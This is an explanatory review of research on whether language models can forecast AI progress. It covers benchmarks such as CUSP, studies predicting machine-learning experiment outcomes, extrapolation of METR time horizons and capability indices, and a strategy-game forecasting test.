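The models predicted the timing of advances best in AI, with an average score of 0.461, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 in the other named fields. AI was among the harder fields for predicting the choice of method, with an average score of 54.3%. Scores ranged from 33% for Llama 3.3 to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 82% for GPT-5.4. The newest models did about as well on AI as on other subjects, and the older ones did much worse. This may be partly because the newer models' training text covered many of the advances, or at least the work that led up to them.

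The six models averaged 49.8% on questions about whether an AI advance would happen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 60.2%, its highest score in any field. But it tends to answer no, and altered questions make up a larger share of the AI set than of the others. By Wu and colleagues' counts, someone who always answered no would have been right on about 64% of the AI questions. The results by topic are a little more encouraging, with averages of 64% on AI benchmarks and 63% on reasoning, but 35% on one family of training methods. These groups are small, and the researchers list only the best and worst of many, so some of the spread must be luck.

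### Missing knowledge or weak forecasting?

A model may fail to foresee an advance because it lacks the relevant facts or because it draws the wrong conclusions from them. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these causes on their sample of 500 events. Each model answered first without search, then with a search limited to information from before its cutoff, and finally with an unlimited search. They call the improvement from the limited search the knowledge gap and the further improvement from the unlimited search the forecasting gap.

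When GPT-5.4 gave dates for events after its cutoff, the knowledge gap was 0.070 and the forecasting gap was 0.436. More background reading hardly helped, while access to later pages raised the timing score from about 0.31 to 0.75. The researchers conclude that access to knowledge does not give a model the ability to forecast.

Searching only older pages did little to improve the predicted dates. GPT-5.4's score for choosing the method fell from 82% to 77%, although with 123 events that drop could be chance. The name "forecasting gap" is misleading, because a model with unlimited search can find the paper and copy its date. Even a perfect forecaster could not match that, since some of what decides when a result appears is unknowable in advance. The gap therefore combines bad forecasting with unavoidable uncertainty, and the experiment can't separate the two.

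Wu and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the forecasting gap also grows with the number of citations a paper receives, which would mean that models are worst at foreseeing the most important advances. Their main example is GPT-5.4's written proposals, where the gap rises from 0.060 for the least cited papers to 0.875 for the most cited, but the most cited group contains only two papers. For DeepSeek R1, which has 51 papers in that group, the gap falls from 0.438 to 0.186.

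### The comparison with people

People also answered questions about 100 of the AI advances. They got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5%. A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance alone in a sample of this size.

People answered after the events, so their lead over GPT-4o doesn't show that they are better at foreseeing AI research. Anyone who follows the field would have heard of some of the results, or at least have known roughly what the best systems could do by then. GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023, before any of the advances. Its results with search suggest how much hindsight could matter. On the sample of 500 events from all fields, GPT-4o scored 53.6% on yes-or-no questions without search, 56.4% with older pages only and 77.9% with unlimited search. Hindsight thus added about 24 percentage points to GPT-4o's score, slightly more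 than people's lead over it.

GPT-4o was also an old model by the time of the study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about six points higher on the full set of AI questions. A fair comparison would give people and a current model the same unresolved questions on the same day, as Metaculus does for world events.

### Do models expect advances too late?

All six models dated advances too late on average, by 5 to 36 months. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a systematic bias towards delay, but the way they chose the events would make even an unbiased forecaster look late. If the bias is real, it would matter to anyone using such models to plan around AI, and it would fit the record of human and AI forecasters, who have often underestimated AI progress.

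CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose that in January 2024 a forecaster considers many possible advances, each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years. She knows this and, when asked for a single date, always gives the midpoint, 30 months away. Her errors average out to zero over all the advances. But a test that ends after 27 months includes only the early arrivals, which come after 13.5 months on average, so her predictions for these are on average 16.5 months too late. GPT-5.4's predictions were 17.4 months too late and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were 15.7. The five-year period is arbitrary and the close match is a coincidence, but the example shows that selection alone can produce a delay as large as the one in the results.

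Much of GPT-5.4's delay comes from being asked about advances that had already happened, rather than from forecasting error. About 71% of its yes-or-no questions concerned advances from before its cutoff, and the questions about dates drew on the same set of events. The average date it predicted was August 2026, a year after its training text ended. In one published question, the model had to say by which date "in the future" an AI system will reach 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. The true date was June 2025. A model that takes this wording literally will name a date later than anything it knows about, so its answer will be too late whenever the advance has already happened.

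The scores before and after the training cutoffs fit the explanation that a model tends to answer with dates somewhat after its cutoff, whatever the question. All four models whose cutoffs fell within the period dated advances more accurately when the advances came after the cutoff. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 0.328 on these and 0.145 on earlier ones. If accuracy depended mainly on memory, the models should have done better on the earlier advances.

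Llama 3.3, one of the weakest models on the other tasks, came first on timing for a similar reason. Its answers cluster around the middle of 2025, which happens to fall inside the test period. If the advances were spread evenly over the 27 months, answering "February 2025" to every question would score about 0.55, more than any model scored. Comparing the models with a constant date, as Wu and colleagues also do, is unfair to the models as forecasters, because only someone who knows when the test period ends could choose such a good date. But the comparison shows that a high timing score need not reflect any knowledge of the individual advances.

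The same problem affects the finding that models date advances most accurately in AI. A model that gives earlier dates for AI than for chemistry by default will tend to score higher on AI, because the test contains only advances that arrived early. GPT-4o scored 0.421 on AI and 0.085 on chemistry. Llama 3.3, whose dates cluster heavily, had much closer scores of 0.554 and 0.447. Some of the advantage may be real, since AI results often appear at short, regular intervals, but CUSP can't show how much.

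CUSP's finding that models date advances too late is weak evidence that they generally expect advances later than they will really come, because CUSP leaves out every advance that hasn't happened yet. It does show that the dates are unreliable. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o have cutoffs only two months apart, yet their average dates for the same advances were July 2025 and February 2028, so at least one of them must be far off. Fewer than 4% of any model's dates were in the right month, and only a third of GPT-5.4's were within a year.

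The dates also contradict the models' other answers. DeepSeek R1 was asked whether a model of limited size would reach certain scores on three tests by August 2025, as the Chinese model GLM-4.5 did. It answered yes with 70% confidence, but when asked for a date, it gave July 2026. GPT-5.4 answered yes to 63.5% of the original questions, which ask whether an advance will happen by its true date, but it dated at least half of the same advances 14 or more months late. It must therefore have contradicted itself on at least about one advance in eight. Anyone who wants a date from such a model should at least ask the question in both forms and see whether the answers agree.

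### Questions with no answers yet

CUSP also has a set of sealed questions, which Wu and colleagues call the Time Capsule. Nobody knew the answers when the models gave their forecasts in spring 2026, so leakage is impossible. One question has since resolved. The models had to predict when an AI system would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test in which AI systems carry out tasks on a computer using its screen, mouse and keyboard. A system reached that score in May 2026, earlier than every model had predicted.

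This looks like better evidence than the backtest that the models' predicted dates are too late, but it has a smaller version of the same problem. Among questions about when something will happen, the first to resolve are those where it happened early. If another milestone takes longer than the models predicted, that error will show up only later. Someone who scores the questions as they resolve will therefore find at first that the predicted dates are too late, even if they are not too late overall.

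Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid this, because they will have an answer whether progress is fast or slow. Given the records as of April 2026, the models forecast the best results on three tests for October 2026, April 2027 and October 2027. The first set of forecasts can be checked at the end of October 2026.

| Test | Record in April 2026 | Forecasts for October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
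| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | 59% to 68% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 68% to 75% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.6% | 95.2% to 96.5% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 92.6% | 93.3% to 94.2% |

The last two rows are a weak test of the forecasts, because the records were already so high that almost any sensible guess will be close. Humanity's Last Exam is a better test. The record without tools rose from 21.6% in June 2025 to 56.8% in April 2026, or about 3.5 points a month. Another six months at that rate would bring it to about 78%, ten points above the highest of the six forecasts. All the models therefore predicted that progress would slow sharply. This may be right, since progress usually slows as a test runs out of easier questions, and the October results can confirm or refute it.

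Two of the models also forecast that record scores would fall, which is impossible because a record can only rise or stay the same. DeepSeek R1 forecast that the record on Humanity's Last Exam without tools would be 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later. GPT-OSS-20B forecast that the record with tools would fall from 75% in October 2026 to 73% in April 2027. Each made a similar mistake on MMMLU. These models seem to have forecast each date separately, without checking that their answers were consistent.

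Most of the other published examples will take longer to resolve. The physics Nobel Prize will settle one in October 2026, but a question on the record temperature for superconductivity stays open until December 2027. Another is whether any system that is not a transformer, the type of network behind today's leading language models, will top the MMLU-Pro knowledge test leaderboard by December 2028.

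## Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

Researchers can score a prediction about a single experiment within hours, so experiments are a convenient way to test whether models understand what drives AI progress. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models how a stated change to a small machine-learning program would affect its score, then ran the changed programs and compared the results with the predictions.

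The programs came from eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The tasks included recognising dog breeds, predicting New York taxi fares and flagging toxic comments. For each task, the researchers started from a program that would have ranked near the middle of the competition. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to it, and then two more changes to each of the four new programs. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 gave usable results. Each AI model wrote the code for its own ideas, and each run could last at most 15 minutes.

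The researchers asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that a predictor could not do well by always expecting an improvement. These had to be changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith, with no hint of the expected direction. Many ideas did not have the intended effect. Kimi K3's attempts to improve a score succeeded only 52% of the time, and 27% of its attempts to worsen a score improved it.

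### One idea from proposal to score

The starting program for dog breeds turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a simple classifier learns to name the breed from them. The classifier's weights then become the starting point for the last layer of a neural network, which the program trains further. When asked for a harmful change, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in the classifier's regularisation, which penalises large weights. It argued that there were few labelled photographs per breed relative to the 2,048 numbers describing each one.

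Each predictor received the competition's description, the complete code, the current score, the idea and the exact changes to the code, and had to predict the new score. The score here was log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers and is better when lower. To compare tasks with different scores, the researchers reversed the sign where necessary so that a positive change always meant an improvement. They then divided the change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task.

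Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29σ and Kimi K3 predicted a drop of 0.17σ, but the result was a gain of 1.00σ. GPT-6 Astra was also wrong, since it had chosen the idea expecting it to do harm. Perhaps the later training made up for the weaker start, but each program ran only once, so some of the gain may have been luck.

Opus 5.5 did much better on a task that involved predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed. The experiment added a column showing whether the giver's username was known, and a known username nearly reveals that the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 predicted a change of +2.96σ and the result was +2.75σ, while Kimi K3 predicted that the score would get worse.

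### How accurate the predictions were

The main measure was R², the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the two have an exact linear relationship and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The slope is how much a model's prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is 1σ larger.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Average actual change per 1σ predicted |
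|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62σ |

Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would yield about 70% of the gain from the best available idea, compared with 36% for Kimi K3. The models also predicted whether each idea would improve or worsen the score. About 43% of the ideas improved it, so always answering "worse" would have been right at most about 57% of the time. All five models did better than that, but Kimi K3 did so by only 12 percentage points.

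Even an ideal forecaster would have a slope below 1, because part of each outcome is unpredictable and the ideas with the largest gains tend to have also benefited from luck. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes, but an ideal forecaster would too. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average, the slope equals R², so an ideal forecaster as well informed as Opus 5.5 would have a slope of 0.49, lower than Opus 5.5's 0.61.

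The last column of the table, R² divided by the slope, estimates how large the real change will be when a model predicts a change of 1σ. Someone choosing experiments needs this number. Every figure in the column is below 1, so by this measure the models exaggerate the size of changes. The same figures imply that, if the average change was near zero, Opus 5.5 had about 46% less squared error than always predicting no change would have given, and Kimi K3 had about 8% less.

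Accuracy also varied greatly by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, although each task had about 34 ideas, so a few large changes can affect R² a lot. More reasoning helped the three strongest models but not the other two. It raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. The models did not favour their own ideas.

The models cannot have memorised the outcomes, because the researchers produced them for the study. But the models may have learned what worked in these old competitions from entrants' public discussions. The researchers told the agents writing the code not to look up entrants' solutions, but did not test how much the predicting models had already learned about them. They also did not ask people to make the same predictions, so the study cannot show whether an experienced engineer would do better.

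### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested people as well as language models. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asked which method would win on more benchmarks. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after the June 2024 knowledge cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1, and the model could search only for earlier papers.

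GPT-4.1 got about 52% of pairs right without special training, and 77% after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs. Their description of the untrained models as no better than random guessing is too harsh, because they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%. Without search, GPT-4.1 scored 42% on a sample of 600 pairs. Some of the gain from training may have come from answering more consistently.

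The researchers also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the trained system on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs, which could easily be chance. The system was also right on 21 of 33 unpublished ideas, a score that coin tossing would match or beat about 8% of the time. Unpublished ideas are a useful check because papers mostly report new methods that beat older ones, which could teach a model to prefer whatever sounds new. In a separate test on the published pairs, accuracy depended little on whether the newer method had won.

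*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) likewise found that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas, though it tested only language-processing leaderboards. The results from October 2026 are more favourable to models without this fine-tuning. This is probably partly because the models are newer, but they also had an easier task, since they saw the complete code and the exact change to it, while the 2025 system saw only summaries.

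### Predicting a benchmark score from its description

Someone planning a new test for AI systems might want to estimate how hard it will be before writing any questions. In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of 767 experiments from published papers, with the names and results removed, and asked them to predict each score from 0 to 100. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 had to decide which of two kinds of numerical method suited an equation. The equations looked difficult but became simple after some algebra. The model predicting the score reasoned that models are often misled by such equations and answered 32, while the actual score was 21.7.

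GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.7 points on average, or 14.0 with search. They had a correlation of about 0.7 with the real scores, so GPT-5 was better at telling hard tests from easy ones than at predicting their scores. Most other methods did little better than predicting the average score every time.

Leakage was a serious problem because GPT-5, using ordinary web search, could identify about 70% of the papers behind the questions. The researchers therefore built a search tool that excluded each experiment's own papers. They also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Its average error was 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average. On the 23 predictions it was most confident about, its average error was 9.3 points. GPT-5 also predicted that the error in the study itself would be 16.0 points.

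As in the Kaggle results, models can put experiments in a rough order but are unreliable about exact numbers. Most of the large errors were on tests that require several steps of reasoning or where the score from guessing isn't obvious. GPT-5 often underestimated how much mistakes build up from step to step, or assumed that a model good at one kind of task would be good at another. Park and colleagues mainly used results from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their study shows how well GPT-5 can predict existing models' scores on new tests, whereas forecasting AI progress requires predicting the scores of models that haven't been built yet.

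### The value of past results

Records of earlier experiments can help more than a better model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. It scores how well each predictor ranked untried changes, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the actual results. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 when it could read results from the same set-up. In one set-up, 13 models scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added only 0.04.

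Records from other set-ups helped less and can be misleading. For example, a variant of the Muon optimiser had mostly improved results on other set-ups, so a simple statistical method that copied from similar experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 on a new one. The new set-up already used Muon, and switching to the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the result would be worse by 0.035.

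In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 past runs to predict what a program would print, including errors and scores. Its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training. Much of this advantage came from knowing the tasks, since the test used new programs on the same 17 tasks as the training. A baseline that used only the records of past runs on each task came within 5% of the real score 55% of the time, compared with 78% for the trained model and 19% for the best larger model.

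Even modestly accurate predictions can save computing time. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues had a model rank candidate programs so that a research agent ran only the most promising ones. This raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. The score rose to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first.

### Can models predict their own success?

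An AI agent that plans research also has to judge whether it can carry out the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models did improve.

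A second experiment offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks of which each model could solve half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Models saw how their earlier attempts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts and made more money, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models' choices were sensible given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

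On longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked the models for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models trained to reason at length did no better than others. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may differ. The researchers did not compare the models with people, who may also be overconfident about such tasks.

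### From single experiments to the future of AI

Skill at choosing experiments matters to forecasts of AI because it lets researchers make more progress with the same computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight research problems. A model or a human expert designed the experiments, the same coding agent ran them, and each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it reaches in 20 hours the score that the expert reaches in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best of at least two experts on each problem.

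The multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When the researchers put this trend into the AI Futures Model, a published model of AI timelines, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and another measure from the same runs supports the change much less. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The problems also give quick, clear feedback, unlike much research.

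This use of the evidence treats AI's research skill as an input to a forecast. It does not show that a model can foresee where AI research will go, because the prediction tests supply the experiments and, like the method questions in CUSP, don't require the model to decide what to try. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave models a research goal and current results and asked which direction to pursue. The models often made stable choices that differed from those of the human authors, and different models shared some of these preferences. The models' choices may be as good as the authors', but they would often be wrong as predictions of what researchers will do next.

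These experiments also use little computing power. The Kaggle programs run for minutes, and the pretraining experiments collected by Wang, Liu and colleagues used models with fewer than 200 million parameters, far smaller than leading systems. A change that helps at that size may do nothing at a larger one, and whether anyone tests it there depends on a company's budget. Past records are also least useful for predicting the results of a method unlike anything in them, and such a method could matter more than hundreds of small improvements.

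Bansal and colleagues leave open whether models can predict the result of several changes in a row. As with a detailed scenario, the chance of getting every step right falls quickly as steps are added. A forecast of overall progress does not need every step to be right, since some errors cancel out. But researchers keep the changes that work and build on them, so an early mistake about which change will succeed also affects the forecast of which experiments come next.

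## Extrapolating the growth of AI capabilities

A forecaster who can't predict which experiments will succeed can still project their combined effect on AI capabilities. The forecaster chooses a measure of what AI systems can do, calculates how fast it has grown, and assumes it will keep growing at that rate. This takes only simple arithmetic, so a language model's forecast of AI progress is useful only if it improves on this extrapolation.

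### Projecting METR's time horizons

The best-known line of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR runs each system several times on about 230 tasks and fits the curve

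p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If the horizon doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) in d days. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. Three doubling times give very different projections for that day:

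| Doubling time | Models used to fit it | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025 | 6.3 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 15 hours |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which means the horizon had doubled every 97 days. The fastest rate came closest, but nobody could have used it in February 2025, because METR (2026) published the two faster rates in January 2026, after fitting them partly to models released during the period in the example. The slowest rate, which is close to the doubling time of seven months that METR reported in March 2025, gave about a quarter of the measured horizon. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that METR had already identified a possible acceleration in 2024, to a doubling every four months, in its first paper. That rate would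 have given about 7 hours.

The two faster rates can be tested fairly only on models released after METR published them. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, a doubling time of 131 days projects a horizon of about 36 hours by that date, and a doubling time of 89 days projects about 62 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week falls within the projected range. But METR had added longer tasks by then, so the 12-hour starting point and the week-long result are not on quite the same scale.

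### How far the measured points can move

The 12-hour figure is uncertain. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The 12-hour figure includes the correction, but the 60-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates it.

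About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the choice determines which projection looks right, since 7 hours is much closer to the 131-day projection than to the 89-day one.

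Better results can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. If METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches a 50% success rate at a longer task length.

METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. In January 2026 its task suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. One of the main authors warned that many readers overstate the precision of the results (METR, 2026).

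More precise measurements would still not show when the growth will end. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results, explains that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, looks exponential at first. If it is fitted only to that early part, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Forecasters therefore have to judge from other evidence whether growth will slow. Those who start from base rates often disagree about this with those who argue from the scaling of computing power.

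### One scale for many tests

Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before the best systems approach full marks. To follow progress for longer, Ho and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values for which

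predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

came closest to the real scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, so the method can compare systems that never took the same test.

The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily. Even so, the best models have improved along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Extending the line gives about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability into time horizon, which gives a projected horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). Because the formula is exponential, modest uncertainty about the slope leads to an elevenfold range of time horizons after three years.

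A test of the method fitted a line to the models available in September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line came out slightly too low, probably because it didn't account for the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The date was chosen as the hardest one for the method, so the small error is encouraging.

One year is a short test, though. With the later data included, Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain had risen from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024. If the faster rate lasted three years, a forecast based on the old rate would be about one unit too low, which is almost the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

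Forecasters cannot use a fitted line to predict a change in its slope, and they need time to detect one afterwards. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but the same procedure gave false positives in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration.

The pace of improvement may be changing again. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review, published in November, of internal data at Anthropic. On Anthropic's index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 and warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

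### Testing forecasters in a simulated world

A language model could forecast better than a straight-line extrapolation if it recognised when a trend was about to break. Testing this requires many growth curves whose endings the model cannot know, and AI's single history provides too few. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) took its curves from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars.

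The researchers let computer players reach turn 60, then gave each forecaster a report on every civilisation's money, land, population and cities, with a history of each. In one world, the Komi hold about 19 cities, and two of their four rivals have lost all their territory. One question is how many cities the Komi will have at turn 240. The game then continues, so the researchers can score forecasts for up to 210 turns ahead without waiting. There are 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones across eleven worlds.

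The researchers can also copy a saved game, change one thing and play on from both versions. In trials they gave a civilisation 500 extra gold or made it a republic, and asked what would follow. This lets them score conditional forecasts, which is rarely possible in the real world. For example, nobody will observe both a 2030 in which spending on AI chips kept growing and one in which it stopped. Lee and colleagues also propose replaying the same starting position many times, so that they can compare a forecast probability with how often the event happens rather than with a single outcome.

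The first scores were poor. The nine models with complete results had average Brier scores from 0.220, for GPT-5.1, to 0.313, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the longest-range forecasts, the models averaged 0.264, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. They answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the reports does not explain the errors. On the numerical questions, the average error was 4.8 times larger at 210 turns than at 30. In a small pilot, ten people did about as well as assigning equal probability to every possible answer would have done.

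Scores in the game correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, so the two tests seem to measure some of the same skill. But the computer players follow fixed rules, unlike companies and governments, which react to one another and to forecasts.

### Why stronger models can forecast worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested whether stronger models are better at forecasting growth, using the game and several other kinds of series. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. The 29 models had scores from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6).

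For each series, the models gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. These forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier penalty over every possible threshold. A forecast whose high percentiles are far above the outcome therefore gets a very bad score.

The table shows how closely the models' capability ranks matched their accuracy ranks. A positive number means that stronger models were more accurate, and a negative number means they were less accurate.

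| Series | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth followed by a sudden fall | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
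| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 (could be chance) |

Stronger models did worse when growth accelerated and then reversed. The reversal alone does not explain this, because they did better on the straight-line series, which also fell. Merrill and colleagues argue that stronger models recognised exponential growth more readily and extended it further. This raised the 90th percentile of their forecasts but hardly changed the 10th, so when growth stopped, the high values were far too high.

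An experiment with four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 supports the explanation. Long-range errors on simulated epidemics were worse for the larger model and worse after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

#### Prompts and scoring

Most of the models saw only unlabelled numbers at first. Telling them that the trend might or might not continue made no difference on COVID-19 or hyperinflation, and helped somewhat on house prices. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, meaning that stronger models then did better. For hyperinflation, naming the subject had essentially no effect, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In one forecast for Brazil in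 the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median values were about seven million times too high.

The choice of scoring rule can hide errors in the tail of a forecast. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60% chance that the best AI system's time horizon will exceed 100 hours by some date. One gives a 10% chance that it will exceed 200 hours, and the other gives a 10% chance that it will exceed 20,000 hours. On a question about only the 100-hour threshold, both get the same Brier score. If the time horizon turns out to be 80 hours, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalises the second forecaster far more.

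Merrill and colleagues found this difference. On the game series that could decline, CRPS at the longest range had a correlation of −0.50 with capability. When they turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers about a single threshold and scored them with the Brier score, the correlation was +0.50. Most tournaments for AI forecasters ask yes-or-no questions, so their rankings would not show this problem.

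#### How strong the evidence is

Most of the tests use series in which allowing for continued growth worsens a model's score and hardly ever improves it. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the trends had broken, and every simulated epidemic ended with a public-health intervention. They did not select the measles seasons for severity, but measles peaks and declines every season, within the period that the models had to forecast.

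The game is a better test, because a decline there is often uncertain. Territory, population and the number of cities each fell in only 35% to 48% of the simulated worlds. The correlations for these were −0.36, −0.12 and −0.10, and none was statistically significant on its own. The only single quantity with a significant result was money in the treasury, which fell sharply in 91% of worlds. The study therefore shows that stronger models often fail to foresee a nearly certain reversal, but it gives much weaker evidence that they misjudge growth that might or might not continue.

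The rankings also compare models with one another, and do not show whether any of them beat a fitted curve.

### Would the same thing happen with AI trends?

Merrill and colleagues did not test any series about AI progress, but METR's time horizon resembles the series that caused problems in their tests. It is growing exponentially, and that growth could slow abruptly if, for example, companies stopped increasing their spending on computing power. A strong model asked to forecast the time horizon in 2030 might therefore give an upper estimate that is much too high.

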